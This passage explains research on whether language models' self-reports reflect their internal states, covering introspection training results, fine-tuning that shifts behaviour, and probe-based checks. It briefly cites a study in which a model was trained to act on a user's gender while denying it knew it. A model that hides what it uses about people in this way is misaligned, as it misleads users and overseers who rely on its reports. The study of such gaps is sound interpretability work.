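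Accurate reports can also appear without any training on reports. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 models of several sizes only to make the right choices for 100 characters. During this training, one 32-billion-parameter model's self-report accuracy score reached 0.83, while its score on the choices improved only modestly, to 0.92. Disrupting the model's internal activity had an effect five or six layers earlier in this accurate version than in a previous, inaccurate one. The researchers suggest that the model can report a preference only once the information is in the right place.

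Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports were worse than chance, so a model can evidently use information about a person and still report it wrongly. Most of the untrained models did somewhat better than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Any gain from training should be compared with that baseline.

Training a model to report its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the fine-tuning altered it, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. The improvement did not transfer broadly to other evaluations or to more general questions.

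Fine-tuning a model to answer "cold" whenever a message has that label will probably make it a better judge of text. But the model may learn a new way to read messages that is unrelated to how it treats the people who write them. Its answers would then look more honest without measuring its internal state any better. Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to act on a user's gender while denying that it knew it, which shows that training can separate what a model states about its user from how it treats them.

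To find out what the training changed, the developer would need to compare probe readings, stated impressions and ordinary replies from before and after training, for users whose traits did not appear in the training examples. If the stated impressions improve but steering the model's earlier internal impression affects them no more than before, the training has probably changed only the report. If the probe readings or ordinary replies also change, the old labels no longer describe the new model, and the developer has to recalibrate.
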